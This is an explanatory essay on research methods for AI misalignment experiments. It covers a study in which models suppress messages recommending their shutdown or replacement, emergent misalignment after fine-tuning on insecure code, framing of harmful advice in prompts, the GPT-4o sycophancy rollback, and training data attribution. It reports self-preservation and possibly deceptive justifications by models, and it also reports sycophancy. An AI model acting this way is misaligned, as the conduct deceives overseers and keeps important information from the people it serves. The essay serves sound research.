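The researchers called a factor strategic if it should matter to a system that pursues goals. They took the idea from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reason to preserve itself and gain resources. They described deciding which factors are strategic as a judgment call.

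The 12 factors have about 7.4 million combinations, too many to run, so the researchers drew a value for each factor at random and independently of the others. They weighted the draws toward goal conflict (present in 75% of draws) and goal instructions (present in 89%), because they expected these to produce more misbehavior to study.

In one workplace, which closely resembles the running example, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can dismiss one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In two variants, the message instead recommends canceling an upgrade or a wider rollout of the assistant. Across the three workplaces, the models suppressed the message in about 5% of runs, ranging from none for GPT-5 to 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers did not vary the threat in these workplaces, so their data cannot confirm or refute a rise from 5% to 10%.

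The researchers preregistered their study, meaning they published their research questions and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the results. They report that they departed from the plan by dropping three models that cost too much to run and changing some details of the statistics, with very little effect on the results.

### The regression and its scale

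To separate the factors, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a sum of contributions into a probability. For a given model and workplace,

P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the factors in a run, each c is the contribution of one value, and b is a baseline. The exponential of the sum gives the *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. With b = −2.94 and no other contribution, the odds are 0.053 and the probability is 5%. If the threat contributes 0.75, the sum rises to −2.19, the odds to 0.11 and the probability to 10%.

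The effect of a factor in this formula is an *odds ratio*, the odds under one value divided by the odds under another. For the threat in the running example,

(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.111 / 0.053 ≈ 2.1

The researchers prefer odds ratios to differences. In their example, one rate rises from 1% to 5% and another from 50% to 54%. Both rise by 4 percentage points, but the researchers regard the first as a much more significant relative change.

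| Change in the rate | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 4 points | 5.2 |
| 50% to 54% | 4 points | 1.2 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 points | 2.1 |
| 33% to 50% | 17 points | 2.0 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 points | 2.0 |

This is a sensible choice for comparing how strongly a factor affects different models, because their baseline rates differ so much. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, its rate cannot fall by 4 points. For a company counting the messages its managers will miss, the difference is still the better measure, because both 4-point changes add 40 per 1,000.

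People also tend to read an odds ratio as a ratio of rates, which is approximately right for rare behavior but not for common behavior. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, says in a note that an odds ratio of 1.5 roughly means that the rate rises by a factor of 1.5. But in two of the 11 workplaces, the models misbehaved in about half of the runs. If the rate starts at 48%, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises it to 58%, an increase by a factor of only 1.2.

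Pooling scenarios can also make the odds ratio smaller than it is in each scenario. Suppose the threat raises withholding from 5% to 10% in one office and from 50% to 68% in another. The odds ratio is 2.1 in each office. The average rate across both offices rises from 27.5% to 39%, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.7. Järviniemi and colleagues avoid this by giving each pair of model and workplace its own baseline b when they combine data.

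### What moved the models

The strategic and non-strategic factors mattered about equally. To measure this, the researchers compared how well the formula predicted the outcomes with only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic ones, all 12, or none. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the prediction by 60 units over using none, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 units when they are added first and 50 when they are added after the non-strategic ones. The average is 55 of the 100 units, so their share is 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the strategic factors' share was between 30% and 70%.

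UK AISI acknowledges that a different list of factors could have given a different split. This share is also only a share of the variation the formula could explain, which was often far from all of it. For a few pairs of model and workplace, the researchers ran each prompt 30 times to see how much of the variation any formula based on the prompt could predict. A larger formula, with extra details of each workplace, captured about half of that predictable variation on average, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less.

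The results for single factors are easier to interpret. Goal instructions and goal conflict had the most consistent effects among the strategic factors. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each of the 253 pairs of model and workplace, and 92% of the significant effects of these two factors were increases in misbehavior. The effects were moderate, with odds ratios of roughly 1.5. Threats and private reasoning had less consistent effects. Among the non-strategic factors, the models responded strongly to instructions to avoid misaligned actions and to instructions about acting independently.

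Much of the apparently larger effect of goal conflict on more capable models came from a single workplace. There, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as the unsanctioned act. The newest Claude models in the study almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, as a careful human assistant might. When the researchers left out this workplace and three others where the misbehavior was debatable, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict were much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

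The researchers varied whether the unsanctioned act would work. For example, an assistant that withholds a message in order to stay in service should have less reason to do so if the sender is meeting the manager that afternoon anyway. These changes had small effects, which the researchers took as some evidence that the models' misbehavior is not strongly driven by its consequences. They add that these details were often subtle, while goal conflicts and threats could fill several paragraphs, and that they don't know whether the models understood the act would be futile. The effects may therefore have been small because the models overlooked the details, rather than because the consequences had little influence on them.

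### Scenarios tuned until something goes wrong

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in the first versions of their workplaces and had to revise the scenarios to get some. They believe this is common in research on misalignment. Revising scenarios this way creates a problem they call *circular analysis*. A researcher might write a scenario with a threat, see no misbehavior, and rewrite the scenario until some appears. If the researcher then deletes the threat and misbehavior becomes rarer, this doesn't show that the model was protecting itself, because the rate would probably have fallen after almost any change.

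Part of the reason is chance. Suppose the engineers try 40 wordings of a scenario, with 20 runs of each, and the assistant's true rate of withholding is 5% under all of them. At least one wording has a 96% chance of producing three or more withheld messages, an apparent rate of 15% or higher. If the engineers keep that wording, delete the threat and run it again, they will probably see a rate near 5%, even though the threat had no effect.

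New runs of the chosen wording with the threat still in place would expose this error, but not a subtler one. The wordings may have different true rates, and the engineers may have found one in which many details happen to combine to produce a true rate of 15%. Deleting the threat breaks up that combination, but changing the sender's name might too.

The researchers took two main precautions when they revised a workplace. They tested each revision on random combinations of the factors, including ones without a threat or a goal conflict, and tried to raise the average rate over all of these, so the tuning should not favor any particular value of a factor. They also chose the models for these tests at random, to avoid tuning a workplace to one model. The protection is incomplete because they drew the combinations they expected to cause trouble more often, and so tuned more on those. They acknowledge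 this but do not consider it a major limitation.

The researchers concede that they optimized the workplace scenarios to bring out misbehavior and that it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings. Some models also noticed that the scenarios were artificial. In 30% of the transcripts the researchers checked, Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least a suspicion that it was being tested. The experiment provides better evidence about which changes raise or lower misbehavior in such scenarios than about how often an office assistant will misbehave.

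### Whether any edit would have done the same

Choosing randomly between two prompts ensures that the difference in outcomes comes from the difference between the prompts, but it does not show which part of that difference was responsible. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this with 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the paraphrase result, the gender result looks like evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

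One recommendation is to compare every deliberate edit to a prompt with a harmless paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. When an earlier study of medical prompts was reanalyzed this way, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The method can still detect real effects, such as a clear gender bias in a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

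The share of answers that change is a different measure from the average effect. If a paraphrase makes the assistant withhold 40 messages it would have passed on and pass on 40 it would have withheld, 80 answers change but the average effect is zero. The engineers' 5 points are a net increase, so changes that cancel out cannot explain them. The paraphrase is still worth running because the threat has the same side effects in every prompt. It makes the instructions longer and harsher, and it mentions replacing the assistant just before a message about replacing it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that small changes, such as rewording the user's request, had practically no influence on misbehavior in their workplaces, which is somewhat reassuring.

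*The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes two estimands that are easily confused. The first is the effect of giving readers documents that have some feature, which random assignment of documents is enough to estimate. The second is the effect of the feature itself with everything else in the text held fixed, which is much harder to isolate. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) points out that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning. The threat experiment estimates the effect of the particular sentence it used. To learn about threats in general, the engineers would need several differently worded threats, which are versions of one treatment. They would also need some equally harsh sentences that threaten nobody, or that threaten to replace equipment such as a printer.

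### The same harmful advice in a different frame

In *emergent misalignment*, a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this after further training, but examples in the prompt can also cause it without changing the weights. In an August 2026 experiment, reported in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether the harmful text itself was enough to cause it.

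In one experiment, researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice in two ways. In one, the prompt presented the advice as the assistant's answers to eight questions, followed by a new question with its answer left blank. In the other, the same advice appeared word for word as excerpts from documents to consult. The new questions came from a set of 64, most of which had nothing to do with money. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of eight examples, then did the same with advice about extreme sports.

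With the financial advice, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned when the advice appeared as the assistant's own answers and 0.6% when it appeared in documents, a gap of 30.0 points (95% interval 19.8 to 41.1). With the sports advice, the gap was 31.6 points. Another language model judged the answers, but human raters who did not know which prompt had produced them found similar gaps.

The harmful advice was identical, so it cannot explain the gap by itself, but the frame differs. The document version has no questions and answers, introduces the excerpts with a heading, and does not end by inviting another answer in the same series. Liu and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by testing intermediate versions, using one set of financial advice and 128 answers per version.

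| How the model receives the same eight pieces of advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, then an open slot | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Documents without the heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that style | 52.3% |
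| Documents, with a request to continue in that style | 68.0% |

The result depends on whether the prompt presents the advice as behavior to continue. The heading and the question-and-answer layout make almost no difference, but someone who had run only the first two versions could have attributed the result to the layout.

A factorial experiment then tested harmful and safe advice, each with and without the request to continue. With financial documents and questions unrelated to the advice, harmful advice with the request gave 54.3%, and the other three combinations gave 0%. If the researchers had started from safe advice without the request and changed one thing at a time, they would have concluded that neither the advice nor the request mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues mostly left interactions out of their analysis, partly because they expected them to be smaller than the separate effects.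 That may be true of their factors, but here the interaction accounts for the whole effect.

The effect also depends on the weights. When the financial advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, the request to continue led to misaligned answers in 52.4% of cases for Gemini and 35.2% for xAI's Grok 4.1. When the same advice appeared as the output of a software tool, the figures were 44.8% and 1.0%. In a screening test with only 32 answers per condition, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either of the original frames. A test this small could have missed an effect of a few percentage points, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as Gemini's.

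Liu and colleagues describe their estimand as the effect of treating the advice as behavior to continue rather than information to consult. This treatment still changes more than one thing, because the two frames give the model different tasks. They acknowledge that ordinary obedience could explain the pattern, since a model that follows a request to continue will match the examples, whether they are harmful or harmless.

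### Why the weights respond as they do

Liu and colleagues also looked for a cause inside a model. In gpt-oss-20B, a smaller model with public weights, they found a direction in the activations that distinguished harmful advice with a request to continue from the other combinations. Steering the model against this direction reduced misaligned answers only modestly, and no more clearly than steering along unrelated directions. Steering toward it did not produce more misaligned answers. The researchers therefore make no claim about the internal mechanism.

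The effect of goal conflict is open to similar doubts. UK AISI asks whether models delete messages more often under a goal conflict because they pursue their own goals against people, because the conflict draws attention to the chance to delete something, or for some other reason. These explanations fit the same odds ratio but lead to different predictions about new situations. If the conflict only draws attention to the opportunity, an equally prominent passage that mentions deleting messages but contains no conflict should have a similar effect. UK AISI considers the results partly indicative of genuine misalignment in such scenarios. The paper states more cautiously that it provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions about models' goals.

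What a model writes before it acts is not conclusive evidence of why it acted. In the variant where a colleague wants to cancel the wider rollout of the assistant, Claude Opus 4 noted that her message was about the model itself. It then dismissed the message, reasoning that direct messages reach the chief executive anyway, although it had been told that he would not see dismissed messages unless he searched for them. Järviniemi and colleagues found such justifications fairly often, and they are unsure whether the model was confused, had another reason it did not write down, or wrote the justification to mislead anyone checking its reasoning.

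More runs with other prompts could narrow down the explanations by showing which changes in the text matter. A request to continue strongly affects Gemini's behavior when it comes with harmful advice from a tool, but hardly affects Grok's. More runs could not show why the two models' weights produce this difference, because each model's training is the same in all of its runs.

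## What is compared when the weights or the training are blamed?

The engineers have to compare models with different weights or training to learn how either affects misbehavior. Saying that one set of weights leads to more misbehavior than another is a claim about two finished models, while saying that a training procedure produces misbehavior is a claim about every model the procedure could produce, most of which nobody will ever train.

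In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction for BERT, a language model from Google, calling a finished model an *artifact* and the architecture, data and other choices behind it a *procedure*. Researchers had published thousands of papers on BERT, mostly using a few released copies. Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 times, varying only the random starting weights and the random order of the examples, and released all 25 models so that others could check whether a finding about one copy held for the rest.

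The two claims have different estimands. Let R(w) be the proportion of runs in which an assistant with weights w withholds the recommendation, averaged over a stated set of scenarios. The claim about two finished models concerns

R(w₁) − R(w₂)

The engineers can estimate this as precisely as they like by running both models more often. With 10,000 runs of each and rates near 10%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points.

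The claim about procedures A and B concerns the average over all the weights that each might produce:

E[R(W_A)] − E[R(W_B)]

Here E averages over training seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. Each training run gets one procedure and yields one rate, so the training run is the unit. Sampling one model 10,000 times measures its rate precisely but still gives data on only one training run, just as 10,000 blood pressure readings from one patient give data on only one patient.

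### Ten training runs

Suppose the engineers carry out each procedure five times and sample each resulting model 10,000 times.

| | Withheld, by training run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 14%, 7%, 10%, 14%, 10% | 11% | 3 points |
| Procedure B | 6%, 10%, 13%, 6%, 10% | 9% | 3 points |

The difference between the means is 2 points. Its standard error depends on how much the runs vary and how many there are:

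√(3²/5 + 3²/5) = √3.6 ≈ 1.9 points

With so few runs, the 95% interval goes from about −2.4 to 6.4 points. The engineers cannot tell which procedure is worse.

If they had pooled the 50,000 samples for each procedure and treated them as independent, they would have calculated

√(0.10 × 0.90/50,000 + 0.10 × 0.90/50,000) ≈ 0.0019, or 0.19 points

The figure of 0.19 is ten times too small. The interval would go from 1.6 to 2.4 points, and the engineers would conclude that procedure A causes more withholding. The mistake is counting samples that share one set of weights as separate evidence about the procedure. The figure is correct for the narrower question of how these five models differ on average from those five.

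Even with a million samples per model, the standard error would stay at about 1.9 points, because nearly all of it comes from differences between training runs. To reduce it to 1 point, the engineers would need 18 training runs of each procedure. With only one run of each, they could not calculate the standard error, because a single run gives no information about how much runs vary.

Pairing can reduce the number of training runs the comparison needs. If A and B are two ways of fine-tuning, the engineers can apply both to the same starting model, then repeat this with other starting models. Sellam and colleagues recommend this design when both conditions can share a starting model. If some starting models lead to high rates under both procedures, that variation cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.75 between the paired rates, the standard error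 would fall from 1.9 to 0.95 points. Sellam and colleagues also provide a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that resamples both the training seeds and the test questions many times to estimate how much the result could change with other seeds or questions.

### How much misalignment varies between runs

Researchers seldom have five training runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in language models, used three seeds and noted that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. The studies that repeat training show that the seed can affect safety.

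Some of the best evidence concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

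Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models. They fine-tuned each on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two training seeds. The models then completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much worse the insecure-code version scored, with an asterisk where the gap is statistically significant.

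| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed neither a consistent nor a partial effect. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only 2 of the 12 models have consistent emergent misalignment. A team that trained Llama-3.1-70B only once could have reported either finding the effect or finding none.

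Labeling the results as successes or failures somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, though, because Llama's gap of 0.99 counts as a failure to find the effect while Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 counts as a success. The sizes of the gaps are more informative than how many are significant, and in Llama one gap was twice the other. Two runs can show that results can differ, but they are far too few to estimate a standard deviation like the 3 points in the worked example.

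Fine-tuning on harmless data can also give results that vary with the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the proportion it fulfilled. A Llama model with one billion parameters fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap comes from random sampling of the answers, but with 440 requests the standard error for one model is at most about 2 points. Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although it was the largest among several comparisons. Every fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than its original, so the direction of the effect was much more stable than its size.

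The variation between training runs also depends on which outcome is measured. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate of needless refusals on one test differed by up to 8 points. An experiment may therefore have enough training runs to study one kind of misbehavior but too few to study another.

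### Where the procedure starts and stops

Even five fine-tuning runs may leave out an important source of variation if they all start from the same pretrained model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports on 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds. Their losses (a measure of prediction error) at the end of pretraining all fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning on the same task, only 15 generalized well, and choosing the models with the lowest loss did not help find them.

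The researchers also fine-tuned seven of the models with fourteen seeds each, and for most of these models the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. The task was artificial and unrelated to misalignment, so the result only shows what is possible. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes, found language modeling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

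*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took copies of a model from different points in its pretraining and gave each the same fine-tuning on insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, so a claim about "fine-tuning on insecure code" should specify the starting model. Fourteen fine-tuning seeds on one starting model would give a precise answer only about that model. A claim that covers models not yet pretrained also requires several pretraining runs.

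The length of training is also part of the procedure, so 8 steps and 40 steps on the same data are different treatments. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task but showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven cases of emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided a significant effect while keeping at least 90% of the learning. Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping early would be a simple remedy, because a Qwen model they followed over five seeds kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun. The two groups used different models and measures, and a nonsignificant difference may still be real but small. Their results are compatible if the best stopping point varies from model to model.

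### What to compare a harmful fine-tune with

Suppose the company fine-tunes its assistant on deceptive sales emails and the assistant then withholds more recommendations. The engineers could compare it with several other models. These figures are invented. The instructions include the threat in every case, and each rate is an average over many training runs.

| Model | Withheld | Effect of the deceptive emails, compared with this model |
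|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on deceptive sales emails | 18% | |
| Original, with no further training | 10% | +8 points |
| Fine-tuned on as many honest sales emails | 11% | +7 points |
| Fine-tuned on as many honest sales emails in verse | 14% | +4 points |

The original model is the right comparator for a company deciding whether to fine-tune at all, but a poor one for testing whether deception in the data matters, because any fine-tuning changes the weights. Fine-tuning on honest emails gives a better comparison for that question, but deceptive emails may also be unlike anything in the model's earlier training data. The emails in verse are included to measure the effect of a harmless but equally unusual dataset.

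Betley and colleagues compared the model fine-tuned on insecure code with the original GPT-4o and with models fine-tuned on secure code or on examples of compliance with harmful requests. They also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code with the user's message changed to ask for it openly, for instance for teaching. None of these comparison models became misaligned in a similar way. The openly requested code is an especially useful control because the assistant's answers are identical and only the apparent reason for them differs. However, it does not quite match the strangeness of the original data, since insecure code is a less surprising answer when the user has asked for it.

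Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment as the gap between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. They chose the secure-code model as the comparison to exclude the general damage that any fine-tuning can do, but that damage still matters to someone about to release the insecure-code model.

Fraser and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from the mechanics of fine-tuning. They trained the model on its own answers to the harmless questions instead of the human-written ones. It became much less harmful than the model trained on human answers, so new content seems to cause most of the damage. A model's own answers are therefore a weak comparator for a harmful dataset, because they contain too little that is new to the model.

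*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports a related problem in GPT-4o. After 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on benign answers written by humans, models began to give slightly incoherent and misaligned responses. A model fine-tuned on benign data is therefore not always a baseline with zero misalignment.

### Harmless but unusual data

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured the effect of harmless but unusual data on its own. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they repeated two informal experiments by other researchers, with datasets that contained no harmful advice. One dataset had 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in things such as art, music and colors. The other had 200 ordinary questions with correct answers that worked in references to feces, such as manure or medical stool samples.

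They then asked each fine-tuned model eight questions from the earlier work on emergent misalignment, 150 times each. GPT-4o mini scored every answer for coherence and alignment, and Gupta and colleagues calculated what share of the coherent answers were misaligned.

| Fine-tuning data | Coherent answers, of 1,200 | Misaligned | Rate among coherent answers | Rate among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
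| Unpopular tastes | 918 | 54 | 5.88% | 4.5% |
| Answers that mention feces | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% | 3.9% |

The paper calls these rates a nontrivial "benign-shift baseline". For comparison, it cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on explicitly misaligned code gave a rate of 4.01%. A rate of that size is weak evidence that malicious content causes misalignment, since harmless oddities in the training data can produce one as high.

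The 20% rate that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o is several times the baseline, and their controls included the same insecure code, so the baseline alone does not account for that rate. But the difference between 5% and 20% does not measure the effect of the malicious content, because the two experiments used different models and judges. Gupta and colleagues show that changing only the judge or its cutoff can more than double a rate. To learn what the malicious content adds, researchers would have to fine-tune the same model on both kinds of data, several times each, and score all the answers in the same way.

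The new baseline needs the same care, because Gupta and colleagues report neither a rate for Llama before the fine-tuning nor any repeat training runs. The figures therefore describe only two particular models, and sampling error alone could explain the gap between 5.88% and 4.52%. Excluding incoherent answers also complicates the comparison, because the fine-tuning itself affects which answers are coherent. If one dataset makes a model ramble more often, the remaining answers may not be comparable with those of a model trained on another dataset. Reporting the rate among all answers as well, as in the last column, shows whether the conclusion depends on this exclusion.

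*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training data, but not the content, changes how much misalignment results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A harmless comparison dataset should therefore match the harmful one in format, length and number of examples. It could also match it in how improbable the answers are under the original model, which is a rough measure of how unusual they are. An exact match may be impossible. If the model has learned to avoid harm, harmful answers are improbable partly because they are harmful, so a very strict match could remove some of the effect researchers want to measure.

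### The GPT-4o update and its rollback

Companies usually change several things at once. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

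OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. A longer post on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described an update that combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that each change "had looked beneficial individually", but its "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

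A rollback compares the whole update with the previous version. If sycophancy falls when the old version is restored, that is evidence that something in the update increased sycophancy, which is all OpenAI needed to know to decide to withdraw the update. It doesn't show whether the new reward, the memory feature or the fresher data contributed, because the rollback removed all of them at once.

The timing complicates even the comparison of whole versions. Comparing Saturday's conversations with Wednesday's would show the combined effect of the new system prompt, the old weights and any change in what users asked. Neither post gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the rollback. OpenAI could make a cleaner comparison internally by sending the same conversations to both versions under the same system prompt.

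Finding out which of the three changes mattered would require a factorial experiment on the training. Three changes make eight combinations, so five training runs of each would mean 40 in total. Suppose that 5% of answers are sycophantic in every combination except the one with all three changes, where the rate is 15%. Adding any one change to the old version does nothing, while removing any one from the update lowers the rate by 10 points. Each change could therefore be blamed for the whole increase, and the three contributions would add up to 30 points when the total is only 10. When changes interact in this way, there is no single answer to how much of the sycophancy was due to the thumbs-up reward.

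OpenAI's account is compatible with this pattern but does not establish it. The company's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy, so a change that "looked beneficial" could have increased sycophancy on its own without anyone noticing. The company also ran A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users, with a small number of users. If users are assigned at random, such a test can reliably measure the effect of the whole update. But the outcomes were ratings, preferences and usage, and people may well give higher ratings to a model that flatters them, so the misbehavior could have made the results look better.

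It is also unclear whether OpenAI should blame this particular set of weights or the training recipe, because the posts describe only one released model. Training again with the same data and rewards might have produced a less sycophantic model or a more sycophantic one.

### Attribution to training data

Researchers sometimes want to trace misbehavior to particular training examples, which they call *training data attribution*. In its classical form, the treatment is one example, z, and the comparator is the same dataset, D, without it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the influence of the example as

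Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

θ(D) stands for the weights that result from training on D, and m is any measurement of the finished model, such as the proportion of recommendations it withholds. The most direct way to find the influence is to train again without the example. For a large model this is far too expensive, so researchers approximate it. *Influence functions* use the finished model to calculate how the measurement would change if the example counted slightly less in training, then extend that small change to complete removal.

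Researchers have applied influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters. The usual derivation assumes that training finds the single best set of weights, which is unrealistic for these models. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) therefore recommends separating the quantity of interest from the approximation used to estimate it. The paper cites evidence that practical influence calculations can track something other than the result of retraining.

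The formula also treats θ(D) as a single set of weights, but training twice on D gives two different sets. *f-INE* (2025) shows that the scores from several common methods change considerably when only the order of the training data changes. A training example might therefore look harmful in one run and unimportant in another.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues make this randomness part of the estimand. In their distributional version, each dataset has a whole distribution of possible models, and the influence of an example is the difference between the distributions with and without it. Researchers can measure the difference in several ways:

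- Mean influence is the change in the average measurement.
- Variance influence is the change in how much the measurement varies between training runs.
- Wasserstein influence is how far the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose that with a batch of emails in the training data, every training run gives a model that withholds 10% of recommendations. Without the batch, half of the runs give a model that withholds 2%, and the other half give one that withholds 18%. The mean is 10% either way, so the mean influence is zero. The Wasserstein influence is 8 points, because turning one distribution into the other requires moving every result by 8 points. This would matter to a company that trains and releases one model, since removing the batch gives it an even chance of releasing a model that withholds 18%.

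Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small artificial curve-fitting problem. Removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. They also tested their method on images of handwritten digits and confirmed the predicted changes by retraining. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends distributional methods to large language models, where checking against full retraining is rarely practical.

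A group of training examples can contribute to a behavior even if each example has a low influence score. Suppose 50 emails in the data show an assistant hiding complaints about itself. Removing one may change nothing, because the model can learn the same habit from the other 49, while removing all 50 might lower the model's withholding rate from 10% to 4%. The engineers have to decide whether the treatment is removing one email or removing the whole group.

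Removing an example can also change which data the model learns from later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* considers systems whose behavior affects their future training data. If an assistant learns from rewards for its answers, deleting an early example may change its later answers, the rewards they receive and what it learns afterward. An estimate that keeps the later data fixed leaves out that part of the effect.

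## What is one case: a response, a conversation, a user or a deployment?

A claim about a training procedure needs training runs as its units, but a claim about a finished assistant in daily use allows a wider choice of units. In the threat experiment, each unit was one run. A unit could also be a manager who uses the assistant all year, or an office that bought it, since the company that sells the assistant has to consider every such office.

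| Unit | What it includes | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Response | One output of the model, such as one sorted batch | Does the threat make the assistant more likely to withhold this recommendation? |
| Conversation | A series of messages and responses, in which the model can read the earlier ones | Does the assistant drop its limits when a user keeps pressing? |
| User | Everything one person exchanges with the assistant in a stated period | How likely is a manager to miss at least one recommendation this year? |
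| Deployment | The model in service, with its prompt, tools and safeguards, over all its users in a stated period | Will the product withhold a recommendation from anybody this year? |

Some outcomes, such as a user's dependence on a chatbot, exist only in units larger than a single response. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports on 810 simulated conversations about mental health, in which the chatbots' behavior became more concerning as the conversations went on. In some it worsened gradually, in others it worsened right after the first exchange, and in others it worsened and then recovered. OpenAI has also described signs of risk that are scattered across messages or become clear only over time. A reviewer who judges responses one at a time could approve every response in a conversation that ended badly.

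### The same events at different rates

Suppose 1,000 managers each have 20 conversations with the assistant in a month, with five responses in each, for a total of 100,000 responses. The assistant misbehaves in 100 of them, which belong to 40 conversations with 20 managers. It therefore misbehaves in 0.1% of responses, in 0.2% of conversations, with 2% of users and in 100% of deployments, since there is only one.

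Companies' own figures also vary with the unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. These estimates describe what users write rather than misbehavior by the model.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
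| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. Part of the gap in the second row could come from different definitions, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs for users but both explicit and implicit signs for messages. OpenAI also warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the figures a lot.

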